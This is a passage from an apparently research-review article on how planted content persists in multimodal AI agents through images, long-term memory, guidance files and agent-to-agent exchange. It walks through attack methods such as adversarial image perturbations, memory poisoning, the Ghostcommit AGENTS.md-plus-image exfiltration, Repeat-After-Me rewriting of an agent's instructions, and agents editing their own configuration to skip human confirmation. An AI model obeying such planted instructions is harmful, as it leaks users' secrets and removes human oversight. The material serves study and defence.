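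Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, found a similar recovery, but only when the user asked the model to look again. They developed the image-swapping test that Fan and colleagues later used. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking normally answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly. When the researchers swapped the image partway through its reasoning and inserted a sentence in which the model proposed to check the picture again, accuracy fell to 34.1 per cent. When they made the same swap but had the user ask for another look in a new message, accuracy was 85.4 per cent. The model paid much more attention to the visual tokens after the user's request than after the inserted sentence.

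However, Fan and colleagues found that a prompt to look again did not, on its own, reliably improve results on five Qwen models. Blocking the model's new reasoning from drawing on the old worked better, cutting the share of old answers from 39.2 to 3.7 per cent. A second look also cannot recover detail that the software has discarded. To save computation, some methods drop most of an image's visual tokens at the first turn and reuse the rest. *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026) shows one such method leading LLaVA-1.5 to swap the wording of two street signs, an error that persisted into the next turn.

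Evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that text models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Using larger models did not prevent this, but switching on thinking mode in Qwen3 models did. In the image-swapping test by Shi and colleagues, however, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points, while the ordinary version lost 17.9. The results may differ because of where the error was. A model that reasons afresh at each turn can recompute an old wrong answer, but in the image-swapping test the long reasoning was itself the outdated text.

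### Pictures that should make no difference

Agents collect screenshots and attachments that are irrelevant to the current question, and these can also change an answer. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant images to questions about a single picture. Across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points with one extra image and 13.3 with five. Five black images of the same size lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the images' content rather than the length of the input.

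Qwen2.5-VL lost 13.1 points of accuracy with five extra images and regained only 2.3 when the prompt named the right one. It regained all of its accuracy when it had chosen the right image and the researchers removed the others. Huynh and colleagues traced the interference by blocking connections inside the model. Blocking the path from the irrelevant images to the text tokens in the middle layers corrected 47 per cent of the failures, while blocking the paths between images corrected 10 per cent. The irrelevant images apparently affect how the model represents the question, so even the direct route passes partly through text. All the images in these tests arrived in one prompt, but a harness that keeps old screenshots builds much the same input over many turns.

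An irrelevant image can also change individual judgements without affecting average accuracy. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to label how literally a sentence used an idiom and to ignore the picture beside it. A picture that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5 per cent of the labels, and one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4 per cent. Agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7 and 54.7 per cent because new errors and accidental corrections cancelled out. A test that reports only average accuracy would miss this effect.

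The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor indicator that an image has distracted it. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) found that distracting objects in a picture made models less accurate without lengthening their reasoning, although distracting sentences in the prompt did lengthen it.

### Visual Memory Injection

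Schlarmann and Hein's attack, published in February 2026, relies on an image staying in the context. The attacker makes small, computed changes to the pixels of an attractive photograph and posts it online. A user downloads it and asks a model where the picture was taken. The model answers correctly, then helps with other things. Many turns later, the user asks which shares to buy, and the model recommends the company the attacker chose.

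The attack uses an adversarial perturbation like those described earlier, with no pixel value changed by more than 8/255, but it has two goals at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255}\ \log p(y_a \mid q_a,\ x+\delta)\ +\ \log p(y_* \mid h_k,\ q_*,\ x+\delta)$$

The first term, called benign anchoring, favours an ordinary answer $y_a$ to an ordinary opening question $q_a$. The second term favours the attacker's message $y_*$ when the user asks the trigger question $q_*$ after a history $h_k$. While the perturbation is being computed, the history repeatedly grows from one exchange to eight turns and then starts again at one. This context-cycling prevents the perturbation from working at only one history length.

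The simpler earlier method maximises the probability of the message after a single prompt. This covers only the case $i = 1$ in the multi-turn equation, where the history $h_i$ is empty. The calculation doesn't make the message likely after a long conversation, or reward normal answers to other questions. When Schlarmann and Hein tested this method on Qwen3-VL, it failed almost completely after the first turn, rarely producing the message when the trigger came later and often producing it in unrelated answers. Adding the anchor made the message appear less often in unrelated answers, but helped only in very short conversations. Computing the perturbation with a fixed history of eight turns worked much better, and varying the number of turns worked best.

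The researchers attacked three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. They used 20 everyday photographs, 20 photographs of landmarks and four targets: a phone, a car that doesn't exist, a political party and a stock. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave the message in response to the trigger and used none of the message's keywords in any earlier answer. The longest conversations had 27 turns: the opening question, 25 unrelated questions and the trigger. Some exceeded 10,000 tokens.

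The attack had some success with every combination of model and target, including in long conversations. It also worked on sets of questions that the researchers hadn't used in preparing it, including a continuous discussion of holiday plans. Rewording both the opening question and the trigger reduced success only slightly. The models often invented reasons for their recommendation, which could make it more convincing. Qwen3-VL was generally more resistant than the older Qwen2.5-VL. A moderate success rate is enough for an attacker, because they can try many photographs in private and publish only those that work.

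The attack requires white-box access to a base model. Images computed on Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other developers had made by training it further, one for South-East Asian languages and one for medicine. The researchers did not demonstrate the attack on a closed model. Each conversation contained only one image. An agent that works from screenshots receives a new image at almost every step, and the later images might weaken the effect. The attack produced a text recommendation, which a user can question, rather than a tool call with exact arguments.

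Because the earlier answers contain no trace of the message, the image presumably influences later answers directly. If so, a harness that drops the photograph or condenses the turns around it would probably stop the attack, though Schlarmann and Hein did not test this. However, dropping the photograph of the café receipt would not remove the extra line once the model had typed it out.

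## How does contamination survive in an agent's memory?

Many agents have a long-term memory that persists between conversations. After a session, software saves extracts or a summary of what happened. Before the next session, it looks for entries that seem relevant and adds them to the context. A line that an agent read on a receipt in March can therefore be in its context in June, even though the harness has discarded the photograph and the conversation about it.

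### From one session to the next

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a test of what different memory systems do with planted instructions, write the cycle as

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the record of session $t$, including the user's request, the agent's actions, the tool results and the final answer. The write operation $U$ combines this record with the old memory $M_{t-1}$ to give the new memory $M_t$. When a session opens with the request $x_t$, the retrieval operation $\rho$ selects the entries $c_t$ to put in the context. Retrieval usually depends on similarity. An embedding model turns the request and every entry into vectors, and the system returns the few entries whose vectors are closest to the request's.

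Suppose the attacker uses the extra line on the café receipt to plant a false preference instead of a request for a bank statement. The line states that the user likes a copy of every expense claim to go to a bookkeeper, and it gives the attacker's address. The user asks the agent to type out the receipt, so the line enters the session record. The extraction step saves it as a user preference, next to true entries such as a home address, typically without recording that it came from a receipt. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to submit the June expenses. The system retrieves the entry because it resembles this request, though it probably wouldn't have done so for a question about train times. The agent then submits the claim and sends the attacker a copy.

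The attack can fail at any of these steps, so its chance of affecting a later task is again a product:

$$P(\text{affected}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

### Ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four routes by which text gets into an agent's long-term memory. An agent may follow an explicit instruction to save something. It may follow a standing rule from its developer to save whatever seems important. It may save a summary when a conversation grows too long or ends. Some agents also turn a completed task into a written procedure for reuse. The planted text specifies what to save on the first route, but the model selects it on the other three. The study lists nine weaknesses that open these routes. Two are in the models, two are in vague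 prompts about saving and summarising, and five are in the surrounding software, which usually saves entries without checking them first.

The researchers then tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases of planted text. Both ran the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, the researchers used a language model to check whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction. If it did, they ran a second session to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. OpenClaw stored the instruction in 34.25 per cent of cases, and 17.40 per cent of the stored instructions changed its behaviour. HERMES stored it in 66.67 per cent of cases, and 64.70 per cent of those instructions changed its behaviour. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent for attacks on OpenClaw and 43 per cent for attacks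 on HERMES.

Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the agents' design. HERMES saves more freely and places its memory in the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool, so a planted entry can go unread. The storage gap was widest for invented facts that contain no instruction, such as a network guide that lists the attacker's website as the usual place to re-enter a password. OpenClaw stored 8.33 per cent of these and HERMES 64.50 per cent. In the email, Slack and web cases, Dash and colleagues supplied the material in a block labelled as untrusted instead of letting the agent fetch it, so the rates could differ in real use.

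### One contaminated tool result

MemoryDojo tests the same agent with different memory systems. It has 155 sequences of sessions, with one task per session. In 93 sequences, all the tasks belong to one field (office work, travel, banking or Slack). In 31 they mix the four fields, and in another 31 the mixed tasks follow a long history of harmless conversation. The researchers added the attacker's text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again. The attacker's goals included sending an email to a fixed address, transferring $10 and recommending a particular hotel.

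Yang and colleagues count the text as stored if the memory contains any recognisable part of it after that session. The retrieval rate is the share of all later tasks in which the memory system gave the agent some of the text. They also report how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, both as a share of the tasks with retrieval and as a share of all later tasks. Before the test, a language model revised the planted text to suit each memory system, using practice tasks from outside the benchmark. The table shows the results for this optimised text in the single-field sequences, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model.

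| Memory system | What it returns to the agent | Stored (share of runs) | Retrieved (share of later tasks) | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | A core block every time, plus search results | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| A-MEM | Up to 5 notes, each on a whole session | 97.8% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Memora | Extracted facts, plus the sessions they came from | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |
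| Mem0 | Up to 20 extracted facts | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | Up to 10 facts about how people and things are related | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% |

The single-field sequences contain 802 tasks, of which 93 come first in their sequence, leaving 709 later tasks. The percentages for A-MEM correspond to 662 tasks with retrieval and 312 in which the agent acted on the text:

$$\frac{662}{709} \times \frac{312}{662} = 0.934 \times 0.471 = 0.440$$

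For Graphiti the counts are 217 and 66, which gives 0.306 × 0.304 = 0.093. In both cases the product equals the measured share of affected tasks, so the attack worked through memory, as intended, and the agents did what the attacker wanted only in tasks where the system had supplied the planted text.

A-MEM and Graphiti both stored the attacker's text almost every time, but differed in what they returned. A-MEM writes a note on each session that can keep much of the original wording. Its search returns whole notes, so the attacker's text is returned with anything else retrieved from that session. Graphiti also keeps the full record of a session, but its search returns only short facts extracted from that record. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the store contained the attacker's text word for word, but the retrieved facts did not include it. Because the test compares complete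 products, which also differ in how much they return, it can't show that one design choice caused the whole gap.

A-MEM's 93.4 per cent is also partly due to the short sequences: 84 of the 93 sequences had ten sessions or fewer. In a five-session sequence, the memory holds at most four session notes when the last task begins, so a search for five notes would normally return them all.

Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the text, probably because it saves only the facts that a language model extracts from the session. Before optimisation, it stored the text in 60.8 per cent of runs. But extraction is a weak filter against an attacker who plans for it. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the planted claim and its trigger in one statement so that extraction would not separate them. They also made the trigger look like a name, because summaries tend to copy names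 exactly. Their attack succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time.

Agents don't always act on the planted text they retrieve, and how often they do depends on the model. When Yang and colleagues ran Letta with GLM-5.3-Flash, the system supplied the planted text for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.1 per cent of them. Optimising the text for A-MEM raised the share of affected tasks from 21.0 to 44.0 per cent, almost entirely because the agent acted on the text more often once it was retrieved. The optimised text worked in the session where the agent first read it in only 19.4 per cent of A-MEM runs, so a test that stopped after one session would have missed most of the damage.

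### The original and its copies

Planted text can come back in a later session because the original entry is still in memory, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. It can also come back because later sessions have written new entries that contain it, which they call propagation. For example, when the agent sends the attacker a copy of the June expenses, the session record includes that message, and the memory may save a second entry listing the attacker's address as the place to send expense claims. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the session records it saves, so retrieving an entry doesn't by itself create a copy. A harness without that precaution would presumably produce more copies.

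In A-MEM, the agent received only the original entry in 37.2 per cent of the tasks with retrieval, only later copies in 13.3 per cent, and both in 49.5 per cent. In Graphiti, the shares were 62.7, 17.5 and 19.8 per cent. In about 63 per cent of these tasks in A-MEM, the agent therefore received a copy that would have remained if only the original entry had been deleted at that point.

Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established practice, which would explain why copies and obedience increased together when they optimised the text. Obedience could also have increased the number of copies, since an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of doing so.

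### After fifty harmless sessions

Most people who use a memory feature already have something stored in it. To imitate this, the researchers loaded the memory with an average of 48 harmless sessions, about 500 messages in all, before running the mixed-field tasks. The table compares the results with those from the same tasks started with an empty memory.

| Memory system | Retrieved, empty memory | Retrieved, after history | Tasks affected, empty memory | Tasks affected, after history |
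|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Even with an empty memory, these rates are much lower than in the single-field test, because most of the tasks are unrelated to the attacker's goal. With A-MEM, the agent acted on the planted text in 22.3 per cent of tasks in the same field as the goal and 3.5 per cent of other tasks.

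The harmless sessions weakened the attack mainly because their memories competed with the planted text for space in the context. A-MEM still returns at most five notes, but it now chooses from about fifty more. When it did retrieve the planted text, the agent acted on it about as often as before (12.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.8). Letta, by contrast, includes its core block in every session, along with any planted text that has got into it. Yang and colleagues suspect that the existing memories changed what Letta promoted to that block.

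Although the rate per task was low, the planted text affected at least one later task in 45.2 per cent of Memora's runs and 31.5 per cent of A-MEM's after the long history. When the memory started empty, the figures were 60.5 and 46.8 per cent.

Harmless sessions after the planted text can weaken some instructions more than others. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, ran up to five such sessions between the planting and the test. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule to invite an outsider to every new calendar event worked 96.7 per cent of the time with no sessions in between and 93.3 per cent with five. For a rule to add personal details to forms, the success rate fell from 86.7 to 50.0 per cent.

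### Waiting for a related request

In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues studied an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. A document causes an assistant to save a false memory about the user, and the memory has no effect until a later request makes it relevant. They paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 attacker goals. Of these, 200 concerned actions by an agent, and the rest concerned preferences, beliefs and ways of answering. They used one reusable text pattern for all the goals.

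The table gives results for the action goals in four models that save memories by calling a tool. The researchers tested the last two stages on the same number of planted memories for each model, including models that would rarely have saved them. "Related" and "unrelated" describe the user's later request.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved, related | Acted on, related | Retrieved, unrelated | Acted on, unrelated |
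|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |

The rates for acting count only cases where the memory was in the context. Claude was protected almost entirely at the first stage. Multiplying its three rates for related requests gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 4 per cent, close to the lowest end-to-end rate that Pulipaka and colleagues report. Those end-to-end rates ranged from 3.0 to 66.0 per cent. For unrelated requests, no model exceeded 5 per cent.

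Claude was much less resistant to false memories that didn't call for an action, and saved 64.2 per cent of them, compared with 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2 per cent under an older attack that hid the false memory in an invented customer review, so the wording of the planted text matters a great deal. The harness also affects the result, as GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

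The researchers also tested 25 of the texts by hand on each of three live services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. They had chosen texts that had already worked in the laboratory, so these results show that the attack works on real products but don't measure how often a new text would succeed.

### Attempts by ordinary businesses

Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a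 trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and some used free tools to generate the links.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many succeeded. It notes that results vary between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, even an assistant that saves only what its user tells it to would save it, which is an advantage over a planted document.

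### When the source is an image

Only a few experiments start from an image, so the step from image to memory is less tested than the steps after it. MemoryDojo, the sleeper memory study, the systematic study by Dash and colleagues, and MemPoison all planted text, and Microsoft's prompts were text in links.

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of formats, presenting the same instructions as plain text, a PDF and an image. Each file contained a quiz question for the agent to answer and, in the middle, a rule for it to remember. They tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, each with two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Max, on 120 files in each format.

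| Agent | Saved from text | Saved from PDF | Saved from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.4% | 61.9% | 47.5% |
| OpenClaw | 99.4% | 67.2% | 54.5% |

Putting the instruction in an image roughly halved the attack's success, but about half the images still changed the agent's memory. Huang and colleagues suggest that images succeeded less often because opening one usually takes an extra tool call, whose output is more likely to be labelled untrusted. That extra step may also have converted the picture to text before the model received it, in which case the result is evidence about image files more than about visual tokens. Rates of action in later sessions averaged 81.7 per cent for Claude Code and 55.5 per cent for OpenClaw, but Huang and colleagues do not break them down by format. There is little reason to expect the format to matter by then, since a saved rule is text whatever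 its source.

*Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, an April 2026 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a small demonstration with a model that read the image itself. The author had ChatGPT draw a puzzle whose solution was a set of false facts about the user, then gave it to Claude Opus 4.7 and asked only for an analysis. In 5 of 10 attempts, Claude saved facts such as a false name and a job as an astronaut. In all ten, its reasoning included a suspicion of injection or a doubt about saving the facts. With so few attempts, the true rate of saving could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent, and the vague request gave Claude no other task to draw it away from the image. The memory tool's instructions forbid saving commands word for word, and the author found it harder to make Claude save instructions than facts. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* had already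 named uploaded images as a route to false memories in 2024.

An image can also contaminate memory without containing any words. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) altered photographs by up to 16/255 per pixel value, using public image encoders as surrogates. A simulated user then shared the photographs with agents. The tests of perturbations on closed models showed that such changes can make a model misdescribe a picture. Some memory systems store a caption that the model writes for each picture, so the wrong description enters memory as text. When the photograph opened a new topic, the agent later repeated the attacker's false claim in about 58 per cent of cases, averaged over five memory systems running GPT-4o. The rates for the individual systems are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each was tested on only 16 questions.

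Bouzidi and colleagues report a similar rate, 61.6 per cent, when the altered photograph replaced one that the user had already discussed. This figure is harder to interpret because, although it is meant to measure how often the agent's answer matched the attacker's picture, it is about 89 per cent of the retrieval rate in all five systems. It therefore probably reflects whether the picture was retrieved more than what the agent then said. The reported loss of correct answers was only about 17 per cent, partly because the surrounding conversation often contained the right answer.

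*Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) applied the same idea to a shopping agent that stores users' photographs and consults them when it makes recommendations. In a mock shop, 85.1 per cent of the agent's final recommendations matched the attacker's goal after it had stored an altered photograph. The agent ran on older models, and the attacker altered the photograph using the same image encoder as the agent's memory. A stricter measure, which counts only recommendations that depended on the photograph, was 82.3 per cent in the main test and averaged 68.8 per cent with encoders that the attacker had not used.

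The highest success rate, up to 99.15 per cent, comes from *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested web agents running GPT-5 models with poisoned images in their memory. *MemVenom* assumes that the attacker can write to the memory directly, and the attack also needs a computed trigger on the page that the agent is viewing. The result shows what a stored image can do once an agent retrieves it, but not how often an agent would store that image in the course of its own work.

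## How does contamination spread through shared files and between agents?

A file can carry an instruction to any agent that opens it. Suppose one agent transcribes the café receipt, including the extra line, and saves the transcript in a shared expenses folder. A second agent, which makes payments, later reads the transcript. It never receives the photograph, and the transcript doesn't show that a stranger printed one of the lines.

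### Ordinary files and guidance files

A planted file's effect depends largely on how the harness loads it. An ordinary file enters the context only when a task leads the agent to open it. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) also describes DeepKeep's InkJect picture, which could affect only developers who pointed a model to the code repository (a shared store for a software project's files) that contained it.

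A guidance file enters the context at the start of every session, and the harness presents it as instructions to follow. The best-known example is AGENTS.md, a plain text file at the top level of a repository with instructions for coding agents working on the project. OpenAI introduced the format for its Codex agent, and *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) lists Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and several others that have since adopted it. An attacker who gets one change into that file can therefore reach users of many different products.

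Unlike a planted memory, a guidance file doesn't have to be retrieved by a search. The agent is probably also more likely to act on the file's instructions, just as HERMES, which keeps its memory in the system prompt, acted on stored instructions far more often than OpenClaw did.

### A picture that the reviewers skipped

On 11 July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed Ghostcommit, an attack that combines a guidance file with an image. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, divides the attack into a delivery stage and a later trigger stage.

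The attacker submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. It adds an AGENTS.md file with a harmless-looking convention for building the software, which refers the agent to a picture for details. The picture contains the harmful instructions as ordinary text. Nothing happens until some time after the change is accepted, when a developer asks a coding agent for a routine feature. The agent loads AGENTS.md, opens the picture, reads the file that stores the project's passwords and access keys, and writes its contents into the new code in disguised form. Once the developer publishes that code, the attacker can recover the passwords and keys.

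Many projects use AI reviewers to check pull requests, and the researchers tried the attack on two of them, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that both flagged the theft as serious when the instructions were in plain text. When the instructions were in a picture, Bugbot reported nothing, and CodeRabbit's default settings exclude PNG images from review. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026) reports that both reviewers also passed a picture that openly described itself as a malicious prompt injection, which shows that they missed the attack because they hadn't read the picture, rather than because its wording fooled them.

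The researchers examined 6,480 pull requests from the 300 most active public repositories over 90 days, and found that 73 per cent of those accepted had received no substantive review from a person or a program. Many of these presumably came from people the projects already trusted, so a stranger would be less likely to get a change accepted without such review than that figure suggests.

Cyber Security News reports that the researchers tested eleven combinations of coding tool and model, and gives the results for these ten:

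| Tool | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2, GPT-5.5 | Exposed the secrets |
| Antigravity (Google) | Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Exposed the secrets |
| Antigravity (Google) | Claude Opus | Wrote the secrets into the code, then deleted them |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 | Refused |

Hyrax, which sells a code scanner, reports ten runs per combination and says that the combinations that exposed the secrets did so every time. Ten exposures in ten runs are compatible with a true exposure rate as low as about 70 per cent. If Claude Code also had ten runs with each model, its record of no exposures in 30 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent.

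### One model, two outcomes

Claude Sonnet exposed the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Claude Code. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) attributes the difference to the harness, which determines what files are loaded, how far a project's conventions are trusted and what safeguards apply. The weights were the same, but each harness adds its own standing instructions and tool descriptions to the context. One harness might present AGENTS.md as the project's rules while another presents it as material to treat with care, so the same model would have different instructions for handling the same file.

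In Claude Code, the attack failed against both Sonnet and Opus. Sonnet read the convention and refused, stating that it was inappropriate to expose secrets, while Opus never engaged with the convention. In Antigravity, Opus carried out the whole procedure before it recognised the manipulation and deleted its work. The comparison changed the entire harness at once, so it can't show which part of Claude Code accounts for the different results.

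The result also doesn't show that Claude Code is safe in general. In tests by Huang, Zhang and Jia, it often saved rules from images, though they ran it with other companies' models and their rules didn't openly ask for secrets. A request to copy out a file of passwords is among the easiest attacks to recognise, so a convention that told agents to install a particular package might well have got further.

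The researchers also built a reviewer that does open images, using Gemma 4, a small open model that runs on a modest graphics card. On 80 previously unseen pull requests, it caught 49 of 50 attacks, including every one that used an image, and raised no false alarms on the 30 harmless ones. These results are good for a prototype, but the researchers did not revise the attacks to get past it.

### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

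In Ghostcommit, the attacker's guidance file has to enter the project through a pull request. Chen and colleagues instead used Repeat-After-Me to make the agent itself overwrite a guidance file. They simulated OpenClaw running as a bot in a channel on the chat service Discord. At every launch, OpenClaw loads several files into its system prompt, including TOOLS.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md. The attacker was an ordinary channel member who could send the bot messages and images but had no authority over it.

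To defend against this, OpenClaw's system prompt forbids the model to follow instructions in outside data, and the harness wraps every message from an untrusted person in further warnings. In each of 100 test cases, the attacker wanted the bot to replace one of the guidance files with a sentence permitting something that was not allowed before, such as reading sensitive files. An attack counted as successful only if the model issued exactly the right command and produced no other output, since a reply in the channel might have alerted somebody.

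| Model | Text alone | Text with an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

The text-only attack was a serious attempt, in which Claude Opus 4.6 revised the messages over 1,600 steps and sometimes invented a whole earlier conversation to gain the model's trust. The combined attack used fixed, fairly simple text meant to make whatever followed look like a message from the bot's owner, and the search concentrated on the image. Chen and colleagues give no rate for an image alone, so the table shows that adding an image can make a failing text attack succeed, but not how well an image would work without text.

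GPT-5.5 did worse here than in the tests on scanned documents, even though OpenClaw's prompts contain more warnings. One likely reason is that the attacker also wrote the message that came with the image, so the agent had no legitimate request to follow instead. An agent that answers strangers in a public channel is more vulnerable than one that works for a single user.

Overwriting a guidance file turns untrusted data into trusted instructions for every later session. The attacker's sentence first arrives in a stranger's message, surrounded by warnings about outside data. At the next launch, the harness loads the sentence into the system prompt, the most authoritative part of the context, where those warnings no longer apply. The attacker can then make a plain request, which the bot's own instructions will permit, without having to defeat the defences again.

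Chen and colleagues then tried this on a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro. One image and one message got the agent to overwrite TOOLS.md, and when the attacker sent a follow-up message asking it to download and run a script, it did. This was a demonstration on one agent, so it gives no success rate outside the simulation. The attacker could then have deleted both messages from the channel, and the altered file would have stayed in place until somebody looked at it.

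Similar attacks have worked on files that control permissions. Many agents ask a person to confirm each tool call. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes attacks from 2025 in which an injected agent edited its own configuration so that dangerous tools no longer needed confirmation. A model may refuse to follow an instruction in TOOLS.md, but the harness applies the altered setting automatically and runs the next command without asking anyone.

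### When agents pass images to each other

Agents that exchange messages could also pass on a harmful image directly. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Agent Smith* with a model borrowed from epidemiology. In each round, $N$ agents pair up at random, and one agent in each pair asks the other a question. The questioner picks an image from its album of recent pictures and sends it with the question. The answerer stores the image in its own album and may send it to another agent in a later round.

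Let $c_t$ be the share of agents that carry the harmful image at the start of round $t$. The infection rate $\beta$ is the chance that a questioner who carries it passes it to an answerer who doesn't. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the chance that a carrier loses it during a round. A chat creates a new carrier only if the questioner has the image, the answerer does not, and the image gets across, which has probability $\beta c_t(1-c_t)$. There are $N/2$ chats, so for a large population

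$$c_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \frac{\beta\, c_t\,(1-c_t)}{2}$$

If 100 of 1,000 agents carry the image and $\beta = 0.8$, the 500 chats in the first round produce 500 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 36 new carriers. With $\gamma = 0.1$, 10 of the original carriers recover, which brings the total to 126. With $\gamma = 0.5$, 50 recover and the total falls to 86.

| Round | Carriers if γ = 0.1 | Carriers if γ = 0.5 |
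|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 126 | 86 |
| 2 | 157 | 74 |
| 3 | 195 | 65 |
| 4 | 238 | 57 |

While carriers are rare, $1-c_t$ is close to 1, and each round multiplies their number by about $1 - \gamma + \beta/2$. The infection grows if this is above 1, that is, if $\beta > 2\gamma$. It dies out if

$$\beta \le 2\gamma$$

The factor of 2 appears because only half the agents ask questions in any round, so a carrier can pass the image on in only half the rounds on average. If an infection grows, it eventually slows down because fewer agents are left to infect. The infected share settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, which is 75 per cent in the first case above.

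With this kind of growth, population size has little effect on how long infection takes. Gu and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Their calculation treats time as continuous. Computing the recurrence round by round, with the number of carriers growing 1.5 times each round, gives about 17 more rounds, which is still a small increase.

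### What the simulation tested

Gu and colleagues simulated the agents with LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. They needed a single image that an agent would retrieve from the album regardless of what it planned to say, and that would then make both the questioner and the answerer produce a harmful output chosen in advance. To create it, they computed an adversarial perturbation using the model's weights and 512 records of chats between uninfected agents.

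In a population of 256 agents, one agent started with the image, whose pixels had been changed by at most 8/255. By round 16, 82 per cent of agents were producing the exact harmful output, and by round 24, 98 per cent were. An attacker who had to break into one agent per round would have reached only 32 agents after 32 rounds. The image also spread when half the agents ran a different model, InstructBLIP, but the researchers had computed the image using both models.

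In the best-known result, almost all of a million agents were infected within about 31 rounds, but the researchers had put the same image into 1,024 albums at the start to save computation. Even at the fastest spread the recurrence allows, going from one carrier to 1,024 would take about 17 more rounds.

The size of the album determines the recovery rate, because a full album drops its oldest picture to make room for a new one. Cutting the album from ten pictures to two reduced the share of agents producing the harmful output at round 16 from 85 to 44 per cent, but the share still reached 90 per cent by about round 24. In some runs with smaller pixel changes, the image kept spreading but the agents stopped giving the exact output, often producing something close to it instead. Counting harmful outputs could therefore miss an image that most agents carry.

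These figures are a poor forecast because the attack needs the weights of every model in the population, and perturbations that dictate an exact output have transferred very badly to closed models. Real agents also don't usually pair up at random or attach a stored picture to each question. Gu and colleagues also tried plain written instructions, both in a picture and as text, and these infected no agents. That result may understate the current risk, since newer models are much better at reading and following text in images.

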